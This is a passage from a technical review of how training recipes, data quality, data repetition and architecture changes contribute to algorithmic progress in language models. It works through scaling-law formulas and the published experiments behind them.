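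This is consistent with the rule that the gain is q_N·q_D, which follows from the formula when both multipliers describe one complete recipe. The rule does not imply that a q_N of 1.4 from one experiment and a q_N of 1.2 from another will combine to 1.68. That would require each change to have the same effect with and without the other.

The assumption matters most for estimates that build up total progress from a list of innovations. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9 by estimates from other studies: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenization. The total is 75.8, but nobody has tested whether the last three gains multiply with the rest. For large models, they scaled down the gains from small architectural changes to account for the interaction they had measured.

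A historical fit, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, avoids the problem because it estimates the total directly, but it does not identify the causes. Training the complete old and new recipes also avoids it. Sanderson and colleagues did this with small models and found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times for changes they expected to help at every scale. Kimi likewise reports that new attention and residual designs, sparser experts, and better training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. A combined figure like this measures total progress more reliably than a product of separate ones, but dividing it among the individual changes requires further experiments.

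## Data quality and repetition as multipliers on dataset size

If a model reaches the same loss after 100 billion tokens of filtered text as after 150 billion tokens of ordinary web text, each filtered token counts as 1.5 ordinary ones, so q_D is 1.5. A repeated token usually counts as less than one new token, because the model has already learned some of the information in it.

A constant multiplier on dataset size describes the effect of random noise in the text well, and it is a fair approximation for the first few repetitions. It fails for heavy repetition and strict filtering, where how much a token helps depends on model size and training length. Better data has recently helped small models more than better training recipes have, at least on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

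### Repeated text

The standard formula for repetition comes from Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, whose experiments went up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further passes were worth less and less. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first, their effective data is

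D_eff = U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))].

The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. After R extra passes, one more repeated token is worth e^(−R/R\*) of a fresh one, and effective data cannot exceed (1 + R\*)·U. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains this form by assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. K passes are then worth U·[1 − (1 − δ)^K]/δ unique tokens, and the exponential is a smooth approximation to that sum.

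Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted R\* = 7.75 to models trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. With that value and 100 billion unique tokens, four passes process 400 billion tokens, which count as 349 billion unique tokens, a multiplier of 0.87 on tokens processed. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens, which count as 763 billion, a multiplier of 0.48. The total cannot exceed 875 billion, however many passes are made.

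R\* varies widely between experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to the runs from the 2023 study, they got 23.8, which would make the sixteen passes worth 1.2 trillion tokens.

### When repetition does harm

In this formula, effective data is never less than U, so repeating text can become useless but never harmful. But real models overfit, meaning they start to memorise the training text and their loss on new text rises.

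Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The effective-data formula explained only 58 percent of the variance in loss among the runs with repeated text. They replaced it with

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U·(1 + R)]^β + P·R·N/U.

In this scaling law, a repeated token counts in full in the data term, but repetition also adds a penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. This version adds one constant, P, and explained 95 percent of the variance. A version that adds four constants and lets the penalty grow faster than the number of repeats explained 99 percent.

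The table converts the penalty back into effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give a model of the same size the same loss. It uses the four-constant version for a dataset of 200 million unique tokens.

| Parameters | Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 8 | 1.6 billion | 0.98 billion |
| 500 million | 8 | 1.6 billion | 0.54 billion |
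| 500 million | 16 | 3.2 billion | 0.14 billion |

Doubling the model's size nearly halves the value of training on the same text for the same number of passes. In the last row, the equivalent dataset size is smaller than the actual 200 million tokens, so the model would have done better with a single pass.

More than one set of experiments has found that repeating data can raise loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. Effective-data formulas cannot represent this increase. The best one's predictions differed from the measured losses by 13 percent on average, compared with 3 percent for a formula with an added penalty.

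Chai and Xiong also measured the value of a repeated token without relying on a fitted scaling law. For each model size, they trained a series of models on fresh text, and read off how much fresh text would match each repeated run. If that amount is U_eq, the average value of a repeated token is

(U_eq − U)/(D − U),

where D is the total number of tokens processed. Over two passes, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Over eight passes, the average was about 0.65 for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less for those trained on 5. The number of passes at which the average fell to one half was roughly 2.7·(D/N)^0.24, or between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter. The familiar advice that four passes are almost free is therefore about right for compute-optimal training, too generous for shorter runs and too cautious for longer ones.

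Even a formula with the right dependence on N, U and R would be incomplete. Chai and Xiong kept these counts the same and changed only the order of the data, so that the model read each part several times before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. Repetition also did more damage with more predictable sources of text.

The choice of formula changes the practical advice. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes with a smaller model, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the older scaling law. The 2023 study used values of E, A, B, α and β fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these explained only 71 percent of the variance in its own single-pass runs. It also used a saturating formula for effective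 parameters, which made oversized models look less useful. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the advice reversed and the saturating formula had almost no effect, because it had mostly been compensating for the poor original fit.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained models using the parameter counts and numbers of passes from each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the older formula's model had 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes, and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The penalty formula's model had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, and reached 17.7. The penalty formula also did better at the two other budgets they tried, although all of these models are tiny by current standards.

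The value of a repeated token also depends on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues changed the algorithm by using ten times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. This raised the multiplier on data by cutting the penalty constant P by about 70 percent, but it also raised the loss on fresh text. With this setting, the older effective-data formula fit much better, explaining 95 percent of the variance among repeated runs.

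Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, objects that the standard law's data term, B/D^β, grows without limit as the amount of unique text shrinks towards zero, whereas a real model can do no worse than an uninformed guess unless it overfits. Bryant's alternative levels off at the loss that such a guess would give and reduces to the standard law when data is plentiful. It predicted larger runs more accurately on all five published sets of language-model experiments that Bryant tested.

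### Quality scores

For quality, the simplest approach is to give each corpus a score and let the score multiply D. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, did this with a score Q, the share of documents that are free of corruption. They took clean web text and, in up to half of the documents, swapped half of the tokens for random ones. They then trained one size of model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, three times each, and fitted

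L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ).

In this formula, quality acts as a data multiplier:

q_D = Q^(γ/β).

In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, effective data scales with quality raised to the power γ/β. They found that γ and β were both about 0.40, with a ratio of 1.01, so effective data falls almost exactly in proportion to quality. They concluded that it falls more slowly, but that treats γ alone as the exponent. With a ratio of 1.01, corrupting half of the documents reduces effective data about as much as removing them. In a parallel experiment on English-to-German translation, they blanked out tokens instead of replacing them. The ratio there was 0.69, so a corpus with half of its documents corrupted still counted as 62 percent of its size.

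One value of γ fitted all three dataset sizes, which is good evidence that the multiplier for random noise is constant over a hundredfold range of data. The experiment used only one model size per task, so it could not test whether the multiplier also stays constant as models grow. Random noise is also a poor proxy for differences in quality between web pages.

Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, scored real and synthetic text instead. Their count of effective tokens is

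D_q = D·exp(c1·diversity + c2·syntheticity).

Diversity is the text's compressed size divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. Syntheticity is high when an existing language model can easily predict the text. Chang and colleagues trained over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the formula to average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks. They obtained c1 = −12.8 and c2 = 0.64. Because c1 is negative, less diverse text counts for more.

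By these constants, a token from their mixture of selected and synthetic text counts as about 3.4 tokens of randomly sampled web text, and almost all of that advantage comes from the mixture's lower diversity. The estimate is not reliable. The diversity score of the random samples varied erratically with their size, and under the formula a token in the full random dataset counts as 3.6 tokens from a 90 percent sample of it, although two random samples of the same web text cannot differ that much in quality. The formula explained 45 percent of the variance in accuracy. The models also made between 9.5 and 48 training passes over their data, so the effects of quality and repetition are hard to separate.

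There is also evidence that low diversity is not always better. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic text for pretraining, reports that gains from uniform synthetic text level off in long training runs, while diverse synthetic text keeps helping. If so, the multiplier for uniform text falls as the dataset grows, and a short experiment would overestimate it for a long run.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

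Filtering raises the average quality of a corpus by removing text. This does no harm when the training budget is small, because the run would never have reached the removed text. With a large budget, however, the model has to train repeatedly on the remaining text. Goyal and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter depends on the compute budget.

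An example using the effective-data formula with R\* = 7.75 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a filter keeps the best 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token corpus, and each kept token is worth three ordinary tokens on first reading.

| Tokens processed | Effective data, filtered | Effective data, unfiltered | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 30 billion | 10 billion | 3.0 |
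| 100 billion | 190 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 |
| 300 billion | 257 billion | 276 billion | 0.93 |

The filter's advantage disappears at around 270 billion tokens. A lab that tested the filter on 10 billion tokens would measure a multiplier of 3, but would do worse with the filter than without it on a run of 300 billion. The penalty for overfitting would make the filtered corpus look even worse, since the longest run passes over it 30 times. A looser filter would do better at that budget, so the best threshold loosens as compute grows.

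Filtering can also change how quickly loss falls with more data. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that careful pruning, which removes the least useful examples from a dataset, can make error fall faster than the usual power law. In the simplest case, the pruned data has a higher exponent, β′, and a coefficient B′. The multiplier is then

q_D = (B/B′)^(1/β)·D^(β′/β − 1),

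which grows with the amount of data kept. Pruning can therefore push the multiplier up as the dataset grows, while the need to repeat pushes it down.

### Comparing losses across corpora

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the standard scaling law to FineWeb and to FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered heavily for educational value, and all five constants differed between the two fits.

| Constant | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
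|---|---|---|
| E | 1.838 | 1.686 |
| A | 216.6 | 601.0 |
| α | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| B | 4,964 | 8,776 |
| β | 0.427 | 0.459 |

Comparing only the data terms means little, though it would give FineWeb-Edu a multiplier of 1.04 at 100 million tokens and 1.42 at 6 billion. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the lower floor to the filtering, which leaves text that is easier to predict, and a model can have a lower loss on such text without being any better. The difference in exponents is also uncertain, because a higher coefficient can offset a higher exponent in the fit.

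Testing every model on the same text makes their losses comparable, but it favours the training corpus most like the test text. Ho and colleagues' example of Wikipedia in the training set is an extreme case. The estimated multiplier can depend on the test text even when the training data is the same. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their language models on different text, the ratio γ/β fell from 1.01 to 0.86.

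For these reasons, researchers usually compare corpora by scores on downstream benchmarks, which can diverge sharply from loss. Chang and colleagues trained several models for about 48 passes over a billion tokens of web text. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model overfitted so badly that its loss on new text was 11.3 nats, against 3.6 for the 125-million-parameter model. Yet its average benchmark accuracy was slightly higher, at 40.7 percent against 39.3. A data multiplier measured on benchmarks is therefore a different quantity from one measured on loss, and only the loss-based multiplier belongs in the scaling law.

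### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Historical fits such as the one by Ho and colleagues cannot separate better data from better use of data. An experiment published in September 2026 separated them directly. The researchers chose a public training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in optimiser, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb's developers filtered a far larger web crawl with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

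Compute budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. For each combination and budget, the researchers varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All runs used the same tokenizer and context length. The researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated how much more compute the 2019 baseline would need to match each score.

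At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. These gains correspond to annual factors of about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

The researchers concluded that gains from the recipe and gains from the corpus were mostly independent. They trained one model at 3.16 × 10^18 operations for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, and found that a fixed effect for the recipe plus a fixed effect for the corpus explained 88 percent of the variance in scores.

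The researchers' figures suggest that the compute gains from the new recipe and the new corpus overlap considerably. If these gains multiplied, together they would be equivalent to 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, times the compute. But the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold per year, which is only about 15-fold over six years. Even the top of their interval, 1.65-fold per year, gives 20-fold.

The two findings are compatible because the first is about benchmark scores and the second is about compute. Adding gains in score corresponds to multiplying gains in compute only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope. A good fit across 49 combinations can also hide a large interaction between the newest recipe and the newest corpus, the combination that matters most here. Multiplying q_N by q_D would have overestimated the combined gain almost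 threefold, even though the effects on scores may be nearly independent.

The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 also depends on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that combines 22 sources such as research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers were not surprised, because OLMES mostly tests knowledge found in English web prose. A coding benchmark might well have reversed the order. One reader argued that the comparison should have used a perplexity-based measure, but that would have brought back the problem of choosing a test text.

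The researchers gave several reasons why the result might not hold for the largest models:

- Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they may benefit more from filtering.
- Developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as is compute-optimal, and strict filtering would force such runs to make dozens of passes.
- Many advances in recipes matter mainly at large scale, because they keep long runs stable or make long contexts affordable.

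The experiment largely avoided the performance loss from repeating data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations needs about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than even OpenWebText contains. The 12-fold gain therefore comes mostly from higher quality per token. It excludes the main advantage of a larger corpus in a long run, which is less need to repeat data.

The researchers also had to choose one recipe and one corpus for each year, and they tuned the learning rate but few other settings. They thought the uncertainty about the recipes was larger than their error bars. The experiment left out better tokenizers, synthetic text and material written by paid experts.

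### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment in August 2025, while arguing that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model with nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but far better results. Qwen3's training data was larger and much closer to the benchmark tasks, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question answering. Millidge compared the model to a student coached for one exam, who may know less than other students about anything the exam leaves out.

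Millidge presented this as a judgement from experience, with little quantitative evidence. The 2026 experiment supports it for small models and general benchmarks. The experiment also supports the point about coaching, since the newest corpus's quality came from a filter trained to improve models' performance.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, builds on Millidge's argument and adds rough numbers. It uses the example of nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay divides this fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the hardware and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show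 only that a large role for data is consistent with the fall in cost. The essay also assumes that the factors are independent, but the measured overlap between recipes and data makes this doubtful.

A reply to Millidge cited Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a few changes in architecture and scaling could account for all but a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. One of Gundlach's co-authors rejected the naive inference that better data could have contributed at most threefold in over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress by loss, which has no simple relationship with performance on real tasks, and they did not attribute the remaining factor to data.

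Much of the disagreement comes from these different measures. Architecture can dominate when researchers measure loss on a fixed text, while data can dominate when they measure benchmark scores, because developers choose data with the benchmarks in mind. No one has yet run the crossed experiment at the scale of frontier models, where the harm from repeating data and the benefits of newer architectures should be larger.

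Most of the corpora in the 2026 experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the data. Another reply to Millidge described a different source of growth, in which companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, pay for data that teaches it, and move on to the next skill. This could go on for years, but a single multiplier on D would describe it poorly because each purchase would improve some tasks far more than others.

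## Improvements whose benefit changes with scale

A constant multiplier is correct only if the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same in small and large training runs. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, such a gain shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. If the slope changes or the curve bends, the gain is scale-dependent, and a multiplier measured on small models will be wrong for large ones.

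Most changes within the transformer family seem to give about the same benefit across the scales researchers have tested. The best evidence for a benefit that changes with scale concerns the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which may account for most of the algorithmic progress since 2012. But estimates of that benefit at modern amounts of compute rely on extrapolating curves far beyond the experiments, and small errors in the curves could change the estimates severalfold.

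### Evidence for parallel curves

Gundlach et al. cite Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), who found that scaling exponents changed little across architectures or optimisers. Some theories of scaling predict this because they derive the exponent mainly from the data, which a new architecture or optimiser does not change.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also support this. Their modern transformer had a compute exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for a version with four components reverted to older designs. Transformers trained with SGD improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW, though the SGD runs were less stable.

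Nearly parallel curves can diverge substantially over a long extrapolation. The modern transformer's measured advantage was a factor of 1.33 at a loss of 5.3, which takes about 10^15 operations to reach. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, that advantage would grow to about 2.7 by 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the typical compute for notable models in 2023. The difference of 0.004 between the exponents is larger than the statistical error in the fits, but imperfect tuning could easily have produced it.

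*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports parallel curves, with exponents of about 0.05, for the optimisers AdamW, the newer Muon, and a modified Muon called MuonMD. Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD. These fits have no loss floor, which makes a difference in slope harder to see. If the true floor is around 1.7, only about a third of the 2.635 loss can shrink, so a gap between exponents would look roughly a third as large.

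Separate fits can also suggest a change of slope where there may be none. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using five optimisers, and fitted the standard scaling law to each optimiser's runs. AdamW's exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.38 for data, and Muon's were 0.40 and 0.27. These imply compute exponents of 0.21 and 0.16, a larger gap than Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers. On their own, the exponents would mean that Muon scales worse than AdamW, but Muon's fit also had a lower loss floor (1.90 against 2.11) and smaller coefficients, which offset the difference. Leaving out a single run could change the fitted constants a lot but barely change the predicted losses.

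Volkova and colleagues therefore used AdamW's exponents, coefficients and floor for every optimiser, and gave each of the others only a parameter multiplier and a data multiplier. This greatly reduced their extrapolation error, which is some evidence that the curves are parallel. But a simpler formula often extrapolates better from limited data even when it is slightly wrong, so the slopes may still differ modestly.

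### Optimiser gains that shrink

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the advantage of newer optimisers falls as models grow. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each alternative. To match the best alternatives, AdamW would need up to 1.4 times as many tokens for the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

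For a model of fixed size, however, the gain from Muon and similar optimisers grew with the amount of data. A constant parameter multiplier would produce this pattern, because the same cut in the parameter term saves more tokens when the data term is already small. With the 2022 constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, a parameter multiplier of 1.3 would be equivalent to a 1.27-fold saving in tokens for a 130-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and a 1.54-fold saving at 160. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 160 tokens per parameter, the saving would still be 1.46-fold. A constant parameter multiplier could therefore explain why the gain rises with data, but not a fall to 1.1 in larger models.

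Tuning could explain some of that fall. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW about twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those published for other optimizers. For their largest models, they predicted the best settings from smaller models instead of repeating the whole search. When they checked the prediction for AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best they found. A less accurate prediction for Muon would make its advantage appear to shrink.

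Other work suggests that the gains last as models grow if researchers scale the settings correctly. According to Volkova and colleagues, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) shows that an optimiser's gain can disappear when the settings are scaled incorrectly. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) cites experiments with carefully scaled settings in which the advantage over AdamW stayed at a factor of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

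*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a change to Muon's weight decay. Carefully tuning the ordinary version removed about 90 percent of the change's reported gain in small models. The share that remained grew from about 10 to 21 percent as the number of active parameters increased eightfold.

An optimiser could in principle change the exponent itself. Ramani and Jain studied a simple regression problem in which some patterns in the data vary much more than others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and learns little of the weak ones, so it wastes some of a larger model's capacity. With data meant to resemble natural language, the exponent on model size was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW, and 0.31 for both a stand-in for Muon and a method that solves the problem directly. Gradient descent always stopped after 2,000 steps, so part of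 the gap may be due to unfinished training. The model has no attention and does not learn its own features, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

### Evidence for different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues also cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in speech modelling. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs, including transformers, mixtures of experts and convolutional networks. They found that the designs scaled differently and that the best one could change with scale.

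If one design had a constant compute-equivalent gain over another, their curves would be parallel and it would win at every budget. A change in ranking is therefore evidence that the gain varies with scale, but noise can also reverse a ranking. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which crossed training recipes with corpora, the GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's on benchmarks at budgets from 10^17 to 3.16 × 10^18 operations but lost to it at 10^19. Patel and Han suspected benchmark noise, partly because NeoX still had the lower loss on held-out text.

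Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain from an improvement as the number of steps the model needed to reach a given loss without it, divided by the number needed with it.

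| Change | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which lets each token consult only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
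| The previous two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes became less harmful as the model grew, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted. But the supposedly independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by nearly half. If that trend continued, the combined gain would disappear in a model not much larger than these.

The experiment is weak evidence for either type of improvement, because two sizes are too few to establish a trend and some of the figures conflict. At 110 million parameters, the lowest loss was 3.535 with multi-query attention and 3.418 with sparse attention, both below the plain model's 3.542. Under the researchers' definition, a version that beats the plain model within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96.

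### From LSTMs to transformers

The scaling experiment by Gundlach and colleagues is the most direct test of a change in slope. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text from C4. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at eleven widths in short runs, then fitted a curve to predict the best rate for any size.

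They then took the lowest loss at each compute budget of at least 10^16 operations, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

| Architecture | Coefficient on compute | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The transformers have higher coefficients because a coefficient is the reducible loss predicted for a single operation of training compute, far outside the range of the experiments. Within that range, the transformers have lower losses, and their advantage grows with compute.

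To find the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, start with the early-style transformer. Its reducible loss would be

74.9 · (1.3 × 10^22)^−0.089 = 0.806 nats.

The LSTM would need

(39.7/0.806)^(1/0.067) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

to match it, which is about 1,400 times as much. At 10^17 operations, the same calculation gives a gain of 29. The next table adds the modern transformer and the alternative convention, in which the LSTM's budget is fixed.

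| New architecture | Which budget is fixed | Gain at 10^17 operations | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-style transformer | The transformer's | 29 | 1,400 |
| Modern transformer | The transformer's | 37 | 3,600 |
| Early-style transformer | The LSTM's | 13 | 230 |
| Modern transformer | The LSTM's | 14 | 370 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 352 for an early-style transformer that splits its compute by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, and add a factor of 3.7 for switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Together these give 1,309, close to the 1,400 in the first row. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, since an LSTM exponent of 0.0671 instead of 0.067 would lower 1,400 to about 1,290. The match suggests that the published figure was calculated with the transformer's budget held fixed, although the paper's formal definition fixes the older method's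 budget, which would give a gain of about 230.

Machine translation results offer a rough check at an intermediate scale. Sanderson and colleagues used the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20 to 50. One transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations did at least as well as a competing model that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of 23. Another used 2.3 × 10^19 operations to match a model that used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of 52. Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict gains of about 90 and 175 at the same transformer budgets. The translation results support a large gain, but not one as large as the curves imply. The comparison is loose because the task was different and at least one competing model used convolutions instead of an LSTM.

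### A better split between parameters and data

A gain can depend on scale even if every constant in the scaling law stays the same. One example is the gain from changing how compute C is split between model size N and data D. Kaplan and colleagues' rule put most of any increase in compute into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the best N grows as C^0.45 and the best D as C^0.55. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error in Kaplan and colleagues' rule to the use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period of fixed length.

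To measure the cost of the older rule, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is correct. They calculated the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule with budget C, then worked out how much compute the better split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is

gain = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The two terms in brackets are the parameter and data penalties under Kaplan's rule. Their sum is the reducible loss, and raising it to the power of 6.512 converts it into compute.

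| Budget under Kaplan's rule (operations) | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 operations. Kaplan's rule makes models too small below that budget and too large above it. At very large budgets, the data penalty makes up most of the reducible loss, which therefore falls only as C^−0.076, half as fast as with the best split, even though α and β are unchanged.

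Gundlach and colleagues also give an approximation for compute budgets of roughly 10^23 operations or more, 6.13 × 10^−12 · C^0.508. It omits the parameter penalty, which is still too large to leave out at 10^23 operations. The approximation gives a gain of 3.0 there, compared with 7.3 from the full formula.

For PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the formula gives a gain of about 26. Ho and colleagues' estimates were far lower, at 4 in March 2024 and 1.6 in the published version. The calculations evidently differ in their assumptions about the scaling law or about how developers would have split their compute.

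The assumption about developers matters because few can have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. For Gopher's budget of 5 × 10^23 operations, the rule gives about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and the formula gives a 13-fold gain. Gopher actually had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a model with the best split between parameters and tokens could match Gopher's predicted loss with about a quarter of the compute, so the available gain was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule many historical models followed.

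### Reconstructing the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues combined these estimates to see how much of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 they could explain. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they multiplied three factors:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for the better split between parameters and data
- about 2.6 for changes they treated as scale-invariant, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts

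The total is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it, and the switch from LSTMs alone accounts for 72 percent. The first version of the paper had a total about twice as large, 6,930, but a similar share of it, close to 90 percent, came from scale-dependent changes.

The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. It leaves out better data and tokenizers because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for them too uncertain. Including their rough figures for both would raise the total to about 17,000, but only if all the gains multiplied.

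The factor for mixtures of experts may be too low. Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this gain also grows with compute. It cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 operations, from Tian and colleagues, and 20 at 10^20, from another study. Raising the factor from 2 to 7 would increase the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. Both estimates come from newer designs than those available for most of the period, so they are better evidence about progress after 2023 than before it.

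Agreement with the 22,000 figure would in any case be weak evidence for the reconstruction, because Ho and colleagues' confidence interval spans about five orders of magnitude and many explanations of algorithmic progress would imply a total within it.

### How much the extrapolation can support

The largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10^17 operations, by the 6ND rule. The fit begins at 10^16, so the LSTM's exponent comes from about a tenfold range of compute. The reconstruction applies the comparison at a budget five orders of magnitude larger. If that budget is the transformer's, as the figures suggest, the reconstruction also extends the LSTM's curve to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI called even the five-order extrapolation heroic, and pointed out that the difference in slope might change with scale.

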